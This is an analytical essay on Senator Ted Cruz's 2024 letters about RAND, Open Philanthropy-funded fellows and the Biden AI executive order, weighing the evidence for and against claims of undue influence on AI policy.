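On 1 July 2024 Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation. He set out his reasoning in the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published:

1. Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to take more than 100 specific actions.
2. In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all the actions due within 180 days.
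3. By then they had hired only 150 people into AI roles.
4. Other people may therefore have done the work, perhaps staff whom outside employers had lent on IPA assignments.
5. Agencies need not report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so Congress cannot easily see who holds them.
6. Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz had both paid for such staff.
7. "In effect", large AI companies were influencing the administration's policy from the inside.

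The inference from the hiring figures is weak. The order contained more than 100 actions, and the April announcement covered only some of them. Many were reports, guidelines and requests for public comment, which career officials routinely write. Even if agencies had finished 100 actions by April, 150 hires would average one and a half new people per action.

Cruz knew of other explanations, since earlier in the letter he listed four ways agencies could have coped: hiring staff, pausing other projects, giving existing employees extra duties, or bringing in fellows on IPA assignments. In two of his four questions, he asked how many Commerce employees had taken on AI work alongside or in place of their usual duties. But in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, his staff replaced the first three options with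 an ellipsis, so that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". They also described the completed 180-day actions as "all required actions". Axios' *Scoop*, the first news report on the letters, repeated the shortened quotation.

Cruz's complaint about secrecy was much better supported. According to Axios, the Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the programme. Commerce was also asking for 39 more full-time AI-related posts, 33 of them at NIST, without disclosing how many AI staff it already had. Cruz's staff had previously raised the matter with the department and received no answer. A senator whose committee oversees the department could reasonably want a list of names, employers and duties before Congress funded more staff.

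Cruz asked the NSF for the same list. In that letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, he noted that the agency wanted money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. The NSF has long borrowed university scientists to run its grant programmes, so a long list would have been weak evidence of industry influence. The employers of the few people working on AI policy would have been more useful to know.

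The last two steps in Cruz's argument move from rich individuals to companies without evidence connecting them. Schmidt had left Google, and Moskovitz financed fellows through a foundation and the Horizon Institute. For Moskovitz, Cruz cited a New York Post article that said the fellows worked at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. Neither example involved a company lending its employees, although the press release raised the possibility that agencies had hired "Big Tech AI employees". AI companies did help pay for fellows in the Senate, through the science association AAAS, but Cruz asked only about executive agencies. He did not mention that Horizon had placed a fellow with the Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell then chaired.

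In a footnote, Cruz named two officials as "closely tied" to leading AI companies. Tantum Collins, on the National Security Council staff, had spent five years at Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, at the AI Safety Institute, had run a research team at OpenAI. Cruz missed Christiano's more recent connection to Anthropic. Christiano had been a trustee of the body that oversees the company until April 2024, when he left to join the institute. That connection would have better supported Cruz's concern about officials handling companies' confidential data than Christiano's old job at OpenAI.

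### The September letter to RAND

Cruz's 13 September letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was broader and angrier. He argued that RAND had an "outsized role" in the executive order. He found this unsurprising because RAND had ties to AI companies that stood to gain from the order and had previously worked with the administration on what he called censorship.

The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his five requests. RAND was to:

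- explain its part in drafting the order;
- identify the staff involved;
- list its federal grants and contracts since January 2021 relating to AI or misinformation;
- list its meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023;
- hand over all documents and research it had given the government since January 2021.

The second request also covered recent hires from the federal government and anyone at RAND paid by another organisation, which would have included Horizon fellows.

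RAND's drafts and a list of its meetings would have done much to show how much of section 4 it wrote. Cruz's final request was far too broad for that purpose. Because RAND earns most of its income from federal research, he was asking for most of its output over more than three and a half years, and he gave it two weeks to respond.

### Binding duties that Congress did not write

Cruz's case is strongest without the claims about Big Tech and censorship. Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order imposed on private companies duties that, as Cruz wrote to Commerce, "Congress never expressly enacted into law". RAND staff contributed to the order, though how much is disputed. They were unelected, and RAND had accepted millions of dollars from a foundation with a declared position on the dangers of AI. Opponents can usually read and respond to a bill or proposed agency rule before it takes effect,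 but a president need not publish a draft order. Companies that would have to report their training runs could not see who had suggested the wording, or argue against it, until Biden had signed the order.

This version of the complaint does not depend on bad faith. Even if RAND's advice was honest and correct, a company could still object that its critics had privileged access to the drafters. Pointing out that most outside advisers have funders does not answer the complaint either, because it concerns advice that becomes a legal duty without any public record of its source.

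The objection has limits. Biden was elected, could reject any sentence RAND sent him, and relied on an existing statute, even if he stretched it. Matheny and Alstott had also publicly presented their main ideas to Congress, and the Commerce Department invited comments on the permanent reporting rules. The objection is therefore strongest against the interim duties, which no outsider could comment on in draft. Publishing the outside drafts alongside the order would have addressed much of the objection.

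### The censorship charge

Cruz presented AI regulation as a continuation of a campaign against speech on social media. In the text the Senate Commerce Committee released, he wrote that the order would let government determine "what content Americans can see and share". Section 4 of the order does not give government that power. The reporting duties in 4.2 concern training, security and dangerous capabilities, and the rest of the section deals mainly with testing guidance, critical infrastructure, biological threats and open model weights.

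Section 4.5, on synthetic content, is the closest thing to a speech provision. It required the Commerce Department to report on ways to label AI-generated material, trace its origin and prevent models from producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people. It also called for guidance on labelling the government's own content. It did not order private companies to remove opinions or false statements.

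A more careful critic could have argued from the red-team tests. The order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI listed "information integrity", which covers misinformation, among the risks. The tests that companies had to report in the interim included any on the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", a phrase vague enough to cover propaganda. A company that had to show such results to officials might have made its model more restrictive to please them.

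That is a plausible risk of informal pressure, and Cruz was right that a reporting duty can have effects beyond the reports. But NIST's guidance was voluntary, the duty applied only to the largest models, and Cruz gave no example of an official using a report to apply such pressure. He relied heavily on remarks by Vice President Kamala Harris to connect section 4 with speech. She told reporters in Britain on 2 November 2023 that AI-generated disinformation threatened democracy. Her remarks came after Biden had signed the order and do not change what it required.

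The evidence about RAND's earlier work is also weak. The Department of Homeland Security hired RAND in 2021 to study which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information, and in 2022 to draw up a research agenda on the subject. Cruz also cited a May 2023 RAND paper that discussed tracking false information in virtual worlds. He did not identify any post that a platform removed because of this research, though such research could help an official who wanted to suppress speech.

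His best example was an April 2024 paper by two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra. They suggested that the government could require AI platforms to have basic content moderation, or make developers liable for what their systems produce. Someone worried about free speech has good reason to dislike those ideas. But the paper appeared almost six months after the order, and Helmus and Chandra presumably did not think section 4 already contained the moderation requirements they were proposing.

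Even the letter's opening quotation is misattributed. Cruz credited the phrase "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court's 2024 case on government contacts with social media companies. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that dissent, which Thomas joined, and Alito was quoting the trial court. The majority rejected the challenge because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the government had censored anyone.

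### Anthropic and the "charitable arm"

Cruz told Matheny that he was "one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and cited the company's announcement of 19 September 2023. But Matheny had stepped down in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice that a commenter quotes under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). The mistake is understandable, because the departure was not widely known and at least one press article in 2024 also failed to mention it.

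According to the correction, Matheny's conflict of interest had ended by the time Cruz wrote, but it existed when Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Matheny was still a trustee then, and RAND had already been advising the White House. Cruz's argument would have been stronger if he had described the conflict as a past one.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on what a trustee does. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" trustees who serve one-year terms and choose a growing share of the company's board. Their legal purpose is to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' interests against the public's. Matheny therefore had an official position connected with a company that the order would regulate, but no shares that the order could make more valuable. His leaving to avoid conflicts suggests that he or Anthropic saw a problem with holding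 both positions, even if RAND is right that he had no part in crafting the order.

Cruz's other personal link was Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct who, he acknowledged, had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. She is a poor example of someone acting for a company, because she helped remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive that month and later warned publicly that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Cruz cited a news story about that warning in his footnote.

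The description of Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies" is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI did not own or control the foundation, and its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was itself a donor to OpenAI, giving it $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit.

Cruz could have described Open Philanthropy's real ties to Anthropic instead. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and moved his stake to his charity only in 2025, as the Washington Examiner reported. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. These ties raise a fair question about whether the foundation could be impartial towards Anthropic, but they don't make it an arm of the company, and neither tie involves OpenAI.

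### The letter on foreign influence

On 21 November 2024, after the election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation, to register with the department.

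Cruz noted that the Centre had commented on federal proposals, addressed a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers in Washington. It was also about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. He inferred that the Centre had helped shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of advanced models, because the draft cited it several times. The citations show that NIST's staff read the Centre's work, which is some evidence of influence but not of wrongdoing.

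His legal argument was muddled. He wrote that the Centre qualified as a "principal of a foreign agent", but the act's term is "foreign principal", and it is the agent who must register. A British organisation can be a foreign principal, so the department could reasonably have asked whether the Centre's American staff or subsidiary had to register for acting on its behalf. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that the Centre called itself "strictly independent" and said it would cooperate with the authorities if required.

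Cruz focused on the Centre's location and leadership. In the passages his committee released, he did not discuss its donors, which included Open Philanthropy. What he described as European influence on American policy was therefore partly funded by American money. That connection would have fitted his earlier complaints about Moskovitz far better than a complaint about foreigners.

### What the inquiries produced

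Cruz's inquiries do not appear to have led to any published findings. RAND does not seem to have released a reply, and it is unclear whether the four agencies or the Justice Department gave him what he asked for. When the Examiner wrote about the July letters again in April 2026, it reported no outcome, and Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

Axios had suggested that a Republican victory in the Senate could turn the July letters into a long investigation. Republicans won, and in January 2025 Cruz became chairman and Trump took charge of the agencies. Cruz could then have obtained many of the records with little resistance, and he would have had good reason to publish them if they showed companies running AI policy from inside the Biden administration. His silence counts slightly against the charge, but Trump revoked the order that month, which removed much of the reason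 to keep investigating.

### The Buchanan records

In April 2026 the Examiner reported on federal records about Ben Buchanan, obtained through a freedom of information request. The records are the most detailed public evidence about an IPA assignment in this network. Buchanan had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's CSET. While Matheny was serving in the White House, he brought Buchanan in under the IPA and asked him to help with AI policy.

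Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and records show that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. His case therefore doesn't fit Cruz's suggestion that agencies used the programme to get talent "at no cost" from interested donors.

The facts support a concern about networks. A senior official recruited Buchanan, a colleague from the think tank the official had founded, and Open Philanthropy had financed both men's work there. Buchanan later became what Semafor, as quoted by the Examiner, called "one of the key architects" of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls in 2025.

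The Examiner presents this policy as one that suited a company in which Moskovitz had invested, but the sequence proves little, since national security hawks also wanted the controls. The newspaper cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also writes that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which is too broad. His administration withdrew Biden's January 2025 rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips but kept earlier controls on China.

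Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. Nothing in the published account contradicts him. The records also do not connect him with the wording of section 4.2, so they are little evidence of who drafted the order.

### Congressional inquiries in 2025 and 2026

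Congress has since investigated many nonprofits, but no inquiry from 2025 or 2026 appears to have targeted Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or RAND's AI work. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026) describes Republican interest in climate policy, the use of charitable funds and foreign influence. *Congressional Investigations*, a selective list of such inquiries kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, has 26 entries from mid-March to mid-May 2026, and none concerns Coefficient Giving or RAND.

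Several inquiries came close to the subject. Cruz questioned the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had worked with state legislators on AI bills, about federal grants it had received under Biden, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. He was worried about public money supporting private advocacy, roughly the opposite of his 2024 complaint. In a May 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee asked Altman whether donations to OpenAI's nonprofit had gone to unintended uses, according to Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing*. Open Philanthropy had donated to the nonprofit, but the letter was about Altman's conduct.

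House Republicans mostly looked for Chinese money. In June 2026 the leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee asked the administration to investigate foreign support for campaigns against data centres. Portuondo notes that the reports the leaders cited did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns (*Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, 2026). The following month, six House members wrote to the Justice Department (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They named the network of Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, and did not mention Coefficient Giving.

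The effective altruism movement became a target again, this time for the executive branch. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "strong arm" the military, and that the Pentagon's research chief called its ideology "dangerous". Both officials opposed new AI rules, and their public attacks added no evidence about grants or staff.

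Democrats will control both chambers, and their subpoena power, from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists ties between the White House and industry among the subjects lawmakers have said they will pursue. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

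## The defence of privately funded expertise

Open Philanthropy's defenders start from the government's shortage of staff who understand technology, which its critics also recognise. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, both sides attributed the network's growth largely to this shortage. They disagree about whether a foundation with its own view of AI should help fill it.

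### Who would advise officials instead

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that ideally every relevant office would have its own permanent experts, partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". He argued more fully to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies alone cannot govern a technology that affects everyone, and that government, which answers to the public, needs independent expertise to do so. If he is right, a senator who turns away a foundation-paid fellow is still exposed to private influence, because a company lobbyist will explain AI to the office instead.

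Zwetsloot thinks pay is only part of the problem. He says engineers and government hiring managers belong to different professional cultures and often cannot find each other, so Horizon tries to match them. One of his best examples comes from outside AI. A fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He concedes that fellowships are too small to meet the government's needs and hopes they will become unnecessary.

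This is a good argument for having experts in government, but a weaker one for letting a funder with a policy goal pay them, since Congress could pay the same people itself. However, an office that needed help with an AI bill in 2023 could not wait for Congress to fix its own budget.

RAND's defence is that advising officials is its job. It began in 1946 as a project for the Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. Its answers to common questions describe its purpose as helping leaders make decisions. If White House staff asked it for help with the executive order, as RAND maintains, they were using it as their predecessors had for decades. That sufficiently answers anyone who finds the contact itself suspicious, but not the complaint that the public could not see what RAND had suggested.

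RAND also depends little on industry. Its *How We're Funded* page reports revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year. Federal agencies supplied about 71 per cent, contributions and foundations about 19 per cent, and the private sector less than 1 per cent. These figures cover the whole organisation, however, and its work on AI security could rely much more heavily on gifts.

Defenders also argue that a donor can support people who already hold a view without dictating it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. The Washington Examiner, a critical outlet, accepted this point but added that some say such donations still give the preferences of the wealthy a larger place in policy debates.

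The difficulty with this defence is that even if nobody at RAND or CSET ever changed a sentence to please a donor, the donor would still have helped decide which sincere experts had salaries, assistants and time to brief Congress. Experts who worried more about discrimination or surveillance would have had less of all three.

### Written rules and assurances

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank focused on defence, had also received several Open Philanthropy grants for work on advanced AI. One in 2020 specifically funded the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing. When Politico asked about such funding, CNAS, CSET and RAND all replied that they were independent, though they have published rather different amounts of evidence for this.

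| Organisation | Rules and records open to inspection | Assurances |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Sole editorial control as a condition of every gift of $250 or more; list of donors | That it applies the condition in practice |
| CSET | Funding policy; list of donors by size of gift; outline of how staff declare interests | That it has complete discretion over projects and recommendations |
| RAND | Research standards; list of funders of $100,000 or more; detailed conflict rules for some health research | That "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis |

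CNAS has the clearest rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, CNAS sends donors a letter stating that it accepts their money only if it keeps full control over the content, so a researcher under pressure would have a document to point to. But CNAS also promises to use the money "in accordance with their wishes". The two promises are compatible if the donor chooses the subject and the researcher chooses the conclusions. CNAS gave much the same answer when Responsible Statecraft (2021) asked about its defence-industry donors, so the policy predates this controversy, though it did not satisfy critics then either.

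CSET managers keep an internal register of staff members' outside interests and may add disclosures to a report or take someone off a project. CSET's public *Funding Policy* describes this procedure, but outsiders cannot see the register. The donor list is public, and Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, "$10,000,000+". Because the foundation's grants came to about $102 million, the list shows that it is the largest donor but not how much more it gave than the others. Google's charity, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia are in lower bands, which somewhat weakens the idea that foundation-backed experts are an alternative to industry.

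RAND's rules are the hardest to assess. Its *Research Integrity* describes staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure only in general terms. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) is more detailed, but it implements a federal regulation on health research and would not cover AI work funded by a private gift. That work falls under RAND's general conflict-of-interest policy.

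RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) requires research teams to report their sources of support clearly and as fully as is feasible. The funding note in the January 2024 study of chatbots and biological weapons is vague and seems to fall short of that. RAND's current list of funders is more informative. It includes an unrestricted gift from National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". Without those last words, a reader would see only the intermediary, as in Horizon's tax filings.

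Rules on editorial control also don't prevent a sponsor from influencing research by choosing the question. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado described industry's influence over the research agenda as one source of bias. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. Matheny's discretion over Open Philanthropy's gifts protected RAND's agenda more than an editorial rule could, though the foundation knew his interests when it chose him.

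### Views from outside the movement

In January 2024, VentureBeat interviewed several people who disliked effective altruism but still thought its critics had exaggerated its power.

Mark Beall had headed AI policy at the Defense Department and helped set up its Joint AI Center. He said officials were working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. His company, Gladstone AI, had taken no philanthropic money or venture capital, but it sold AI training and testing to government, so it had a commercial reason to want officials to take the risks seriously.

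Beall's account makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy introduced the government to AI risk. It also complicates the defenders' argument about expertise, because at least one department had knowledgeable people before the foundation's network arrived, though Congress may still have had very few.

Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, thought that neither effective altruism nor its opposite, the "accelerationist" belief in faster technological progress, was "particularly helpful" to policy. But he did not believe that either could capture RAND, because its staff came from so many disciplines and backgrounds. "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda," he said. His confidence in his employer is weak evidence, but he was willing to criticise a philosophy associated with RAND's president publicly and under his own name, which is better evidence that staff could dissent.

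Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thought it wrong to assume that the push to secure model weights had purely cynical business motives. But he had seen very little interest from effective altruists in how the normal use of AI affects society and children's development.

### The argument among effective altruists

On the effective altruism movement's forum, some members called Politico's coverage unfair, saying it held critics to a lower standard than defenders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had asked what claims of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were to come true. Effective altruists had written about both questions at length, but Politico didn't describe their answers. This is a reasonable complaint about how the article treated the risks, but it doesn't address what the article reported about money and jobs.

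Others thought the coverage was largely accurate, or at least legitimate. One commenter defended Open Philanthropy's intentions but thought it was fair to report on its investments, board seats and family ties to AI companies. They guessed, with 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with companies' and foundations' ordinary dealings with Congress. POGO's findings about other fellowships give that guess some support. Another member, who compiled a list of the Politico articles, thought the reporter had been no harsher on effective altruism than on other lobbies he covered.

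Some people who worked on AI policy and shared Open Philanthropy's worries thought the foundation had become so afraid of bad publicity that it seemed evasive, and that it had acquired a poor reputation in Washington anyway. One of them accepted that a funder must sometimes be tactful, but thought the foundation played down how far a single billionaire's preferences limited its grants. A member of its staff replied that grantees often disagreed with the foundation and with one another. When others pressed the point in a comment thread, the staff member acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, and said the team recommended such projects to other donors. A congressional office trying to judge whether the network was nonpartisan would have wanted to know this, but was unlikely to see the thread.

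*Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, an earlier essay about Open Philanthropy's approach, had already expressed this caution, reporting "significantly fewer benefits and greater costs" in public discussion than before. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, the notes to a podcast about the foundation, quoted a funder who said more bluntly that extra information became extra "attack surface area", so it was better to be "less legible". The funder was talking about critics inside the movement, but the same habit would have served the foundation badly with reporters and Congress.

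Members also disagreed about whether to answer hostile coverage. Some feared that unchallenged accusations would become widely accepted. Others doubted that rebuttals would achieve much, because people who studied AI's present harms had a real grievance. Those people believed the movement had ignored their work and failed to support them when they needed it. The members who doubted rebuttals preferred practical cooperation, such as backing bills that addressed both present harms and the risks the movement focused on. One commenter wanted members to collect criticism privately so that hostile readers could not use it, but this would have been hard to explain to a reporter already asking about secrecy.

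Levine and Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, both replied to Politico. But Open Philanthropy made a mistake by withholding simple facts it could easily have disclosed, such as its later spending on the fellows.

### New staff and a new name

The foundation hired its first director of communications in the summer of 2024. In December 2025, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that critical stories, particularly Politico's, had bothered the foundation, and that it had recently added experienced political communications staff and changed its name.

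Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives other reasons for the change and does not mention the coverage. The organisation had worked mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna but was now running funds with many donors, including a fund of more than $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. People also confused it with better-known organisations. Its leaders debated a new name in February 2025, hired a naming agency and announced the result in November. These reasons are credible. A wish to escape bad publicity could also have played a part, though critics were attacking Coefficient Giving by its new name within months.

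The word "open" had also become a problem. When the foundation chose the old name in 2014, it published notes of nearly every conversation with experts and wrote candidly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. Coefficient Giving now writes that this "kind of radical transparency didn't scale well." Its new website replaces the central grants database with featured grants for each fund. Donors may find this easier to follow, but it could make it harder to add up the grants to a recipient such as RAND.

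### Who promoted the scrutiny

Some of the foundation's defenders suspect that AI companies and their investors promoted the story about its influence. There is good evidence that something like this happened in 2025. Tani writes that allies of the accelerationists "went to work in the media", pointing out where they believed effective altruists had influenced Biden officials and Democratic staff.

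OpenAI also complained to NBC News about a report that the company had sent legal threats to nonprofits critical of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms, paid the reporter. The story featured the Future of Life Institute, one of the centre's funders. NBC added a disclosure. Coefficient Giving also funds Tarbell, and the arrangement closely resembles Horizon's. The Washington Examiner published an article critical of Tarbell at about the time Tani began asking questions.

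The campaign grew in 2026, when a conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, published a report on a "doomer" network with Coefficient Giving at its centre, and the New York Post covered it. The Post quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group, without explaining who funded the group. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary that calls the Post's article deceptive, draws on other reporting to describe the group's funding and activities. Build American AI is part of the operation around Leading the Future, a political fund that raised $125 million in 2025. The fund's contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat.

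The other side also has corporate money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which was set up to oppose Leading the Future and does not have to disclose its donors.

None of this explains the scrutiny of 2023. Tani mentions Politico's original investigation but does not report that anyone in the industry supplied it. The most prominent critics in that investigation, Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, were not arguing for accelerationism; they wanted lawmakers to deal with harms that AI companies were already causing. Industry may have contributed to the story about RAND and NIST, however, since one of its unnamed sources worked for a large technology company.

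Even a hostile motive would not make a criticism false. OpenAI was right that NBC's reporter had a funder with an interest in the story, but the evidence for whether OpenAI had sent the threats was in the letters. RAND's defenders likewise say that readers should judge its research by the evidence, not by its donors. By that standard, they can't dismiss the Examiner's federal records about Ben Buchanan because the newspaper is unfriendly. The government produced those records, and anyone can check them.

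Motive matters more when readers have to rely on someone's word, as with an anonymous source. It also affects what a critic leaves out, as the Bull Moose Project's figures show. The Post reported a headline total of $5.9 billion already spent, but only $611 million in donations, about a tenth as much, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Even if both numbers are correct, the impression of a $5.9 billion campaign about AI would be wrong, particularly as Coefficient Giving has given far more to global health than to AI.

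## Did the money change the advice?

In October 2023 RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's gifts had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about long-term AI risk. Even if that is true, Open Philanthropy could have influenced policy by choosing experts who already agreed with it, or by giving those experts more staff and reach than they would otherwise have had.

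| What the donor does | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Alters conclusions | Experts change position after the money arrives or is promised, edit drafts after talking to the donor, or drop findings the donor would dislike |
| Chooses experts who agree | Experts hold the position before the money arrives, the donor praises their record or outlook, and experts who disagree go without |
| Gives experts more reach | Positions stay much the same, but the experts hire more staff, publish more and brief more officials |

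### What Matheny believed before the gifts

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was working on catastrophic risk long before Open Philanthropy gave RAND its first AI grant. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) said that a World Bank report on how cheaply health programmes could save lives led him into global health. He worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, then turned to engineered diseases in 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch. He later studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the biography published with his talk *Government-driven science and technology* (Matheny, 2016).

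By 2017 he was running IARPA, and he mainly told the audience that more of them should work in government, even for only two to five years. He named the National Security Council, the White House budget office and the congressional appropriations committees, among others. He said junior staff there could have "incredible influence", and calculated that a 10 per cent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. He added that contractors and think tanks also shape officials' decisions. He ended by inviting people who wanted jobs in national security or catastrophic risk to contact him.

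A former Defense Department official told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny had since acted on every one of his calls to "explicitly infiltrate" such places. That is a hostile description of careers advice, much of which was about global health and animal welfare. Matheny did not mention licensing or compute limits. RAND replied that he wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service and considers a wide range of views essential. Still, he plainly wanted people who shared his priorities in influential jobs, and he later used part of the first RAND gift to start a technology policy training programme, which gave him a way to help some of them.

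There is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy chose someone who already agreed with it. The foundation had backed Jason Matheny at CSET, and it openly praised his record when it began giving to RAND. RAND's board, not Open Philanthropy, made him president. The foundation trusted him, and it funded the much larger institution he now led and let him decide how to spend the money.

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center for biological and technological risks, gave VentureBeat a more innocent explanation for the overlap. He said that effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably dealt with them. A funder looking for experienced people would therefore have found mostly sympathisers. This is probably right, but Open Philanthropy had helped create that pool of candidates by spending hundreds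 of millions of dollars on building the field.

### Alstott's licensing proposal

If the gifts changed RAND's conclusions, its experts should have reached those conclusions after learning that the money was coming. The best test is the plan that Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist, sent to several members of the Omidyar Network on 19 April 2023. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wanted to get Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared the detailed proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

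Open Philanthropy made its first gift for this work in the same month, but the document had already reached 40 people by 19 April, so it was probably under way before the money came. Matheny had told senators in March 2023 that officials should consider tracking high-performance computing hardware. Both men therefore seem to have held the core of their position before RAND had the foundation's money.

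This does not quite rule out an effect on the advice. Large gifts usually follow weeks or months of discussion, and someone who expects a grant may start writing what the donor wants to read. It is not publicly known when Matheny and the foundation began talking about RAND. Open Philanthropy had also funded his work at CSET years earlier. But his 2017 talk came before CSET existed, so the foundation's grants to his two institutions can't explain his general outlook. At most they could explain a particular recommendation, such as licensing.

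RAND's advice became more specific after the first gift. Matheny gave no thresholds in March and three in June, and Alstott had six recommendations by September. The money may have paid for the time to work these out. Congress was also asking more detailed questions by then, which would also have made the advice more specific. There is little sign that RAND's position became stricter as more gifts arrived, because licensing, its most restrictive proposal, was already in the April document.

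The way Alstott circulated the plan is more troubling than its date. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday explained that the proposal was not yet final, which is a reasonable thing to say about a draft shared with a few colleagues, but less so about one sent to 40 people who help write laws. RAND's peer review and funding notes apply mainly to research it publishes. The congressional staff were getting a RAND scientist's advice without either safeguard, so RAND's rules on independence are little help in judging this document.

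### How large the gifts were

RAND as a whole could have lost Open Philanthropy's support without much difficulty. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to 30 September 2023 show total revenue of $501.7 million, including about $25 million in investment gains. Open Philanthropy's two gifts that year, in April and May, totalled $15.5 million, or $19.5 million if the May gift had already grown to its final size. That is 3 or 4 per cent of revenue. The October 2023 gift falls in RAND's next financial year. Federal agencies supplied 88 per cent of RAND's revenue from American contracts and grants.

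The gifts look much larger beside RAND's other donations. Contributions rose from $14.8 million to $74.6 million in a single year, and the foundation's two gifts would account for between a fifth and a quarter of the new total. The part of these contributions that came without donor restrictions rose from $0.4 million to $32.4 million. If RAND recorded both gifts there, which their discretionary terms suggest but do not prove, Open Philanthropy supplied about half of this money or more. (RAND's accounts put some foundation grants under a different heading, so all these shares are approximate.)

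Unrestricted money is worth more to a research organisation than its share of revenue implies. Under a federal contract the client normally chooses the question, whereas a discretionary gift lets RAND's president decide what to study. In 2017 Matheny said he had joined the government because other people were better researchers than he was and he wanted to get more funding to them. The gifts let him do much the same at RAND.

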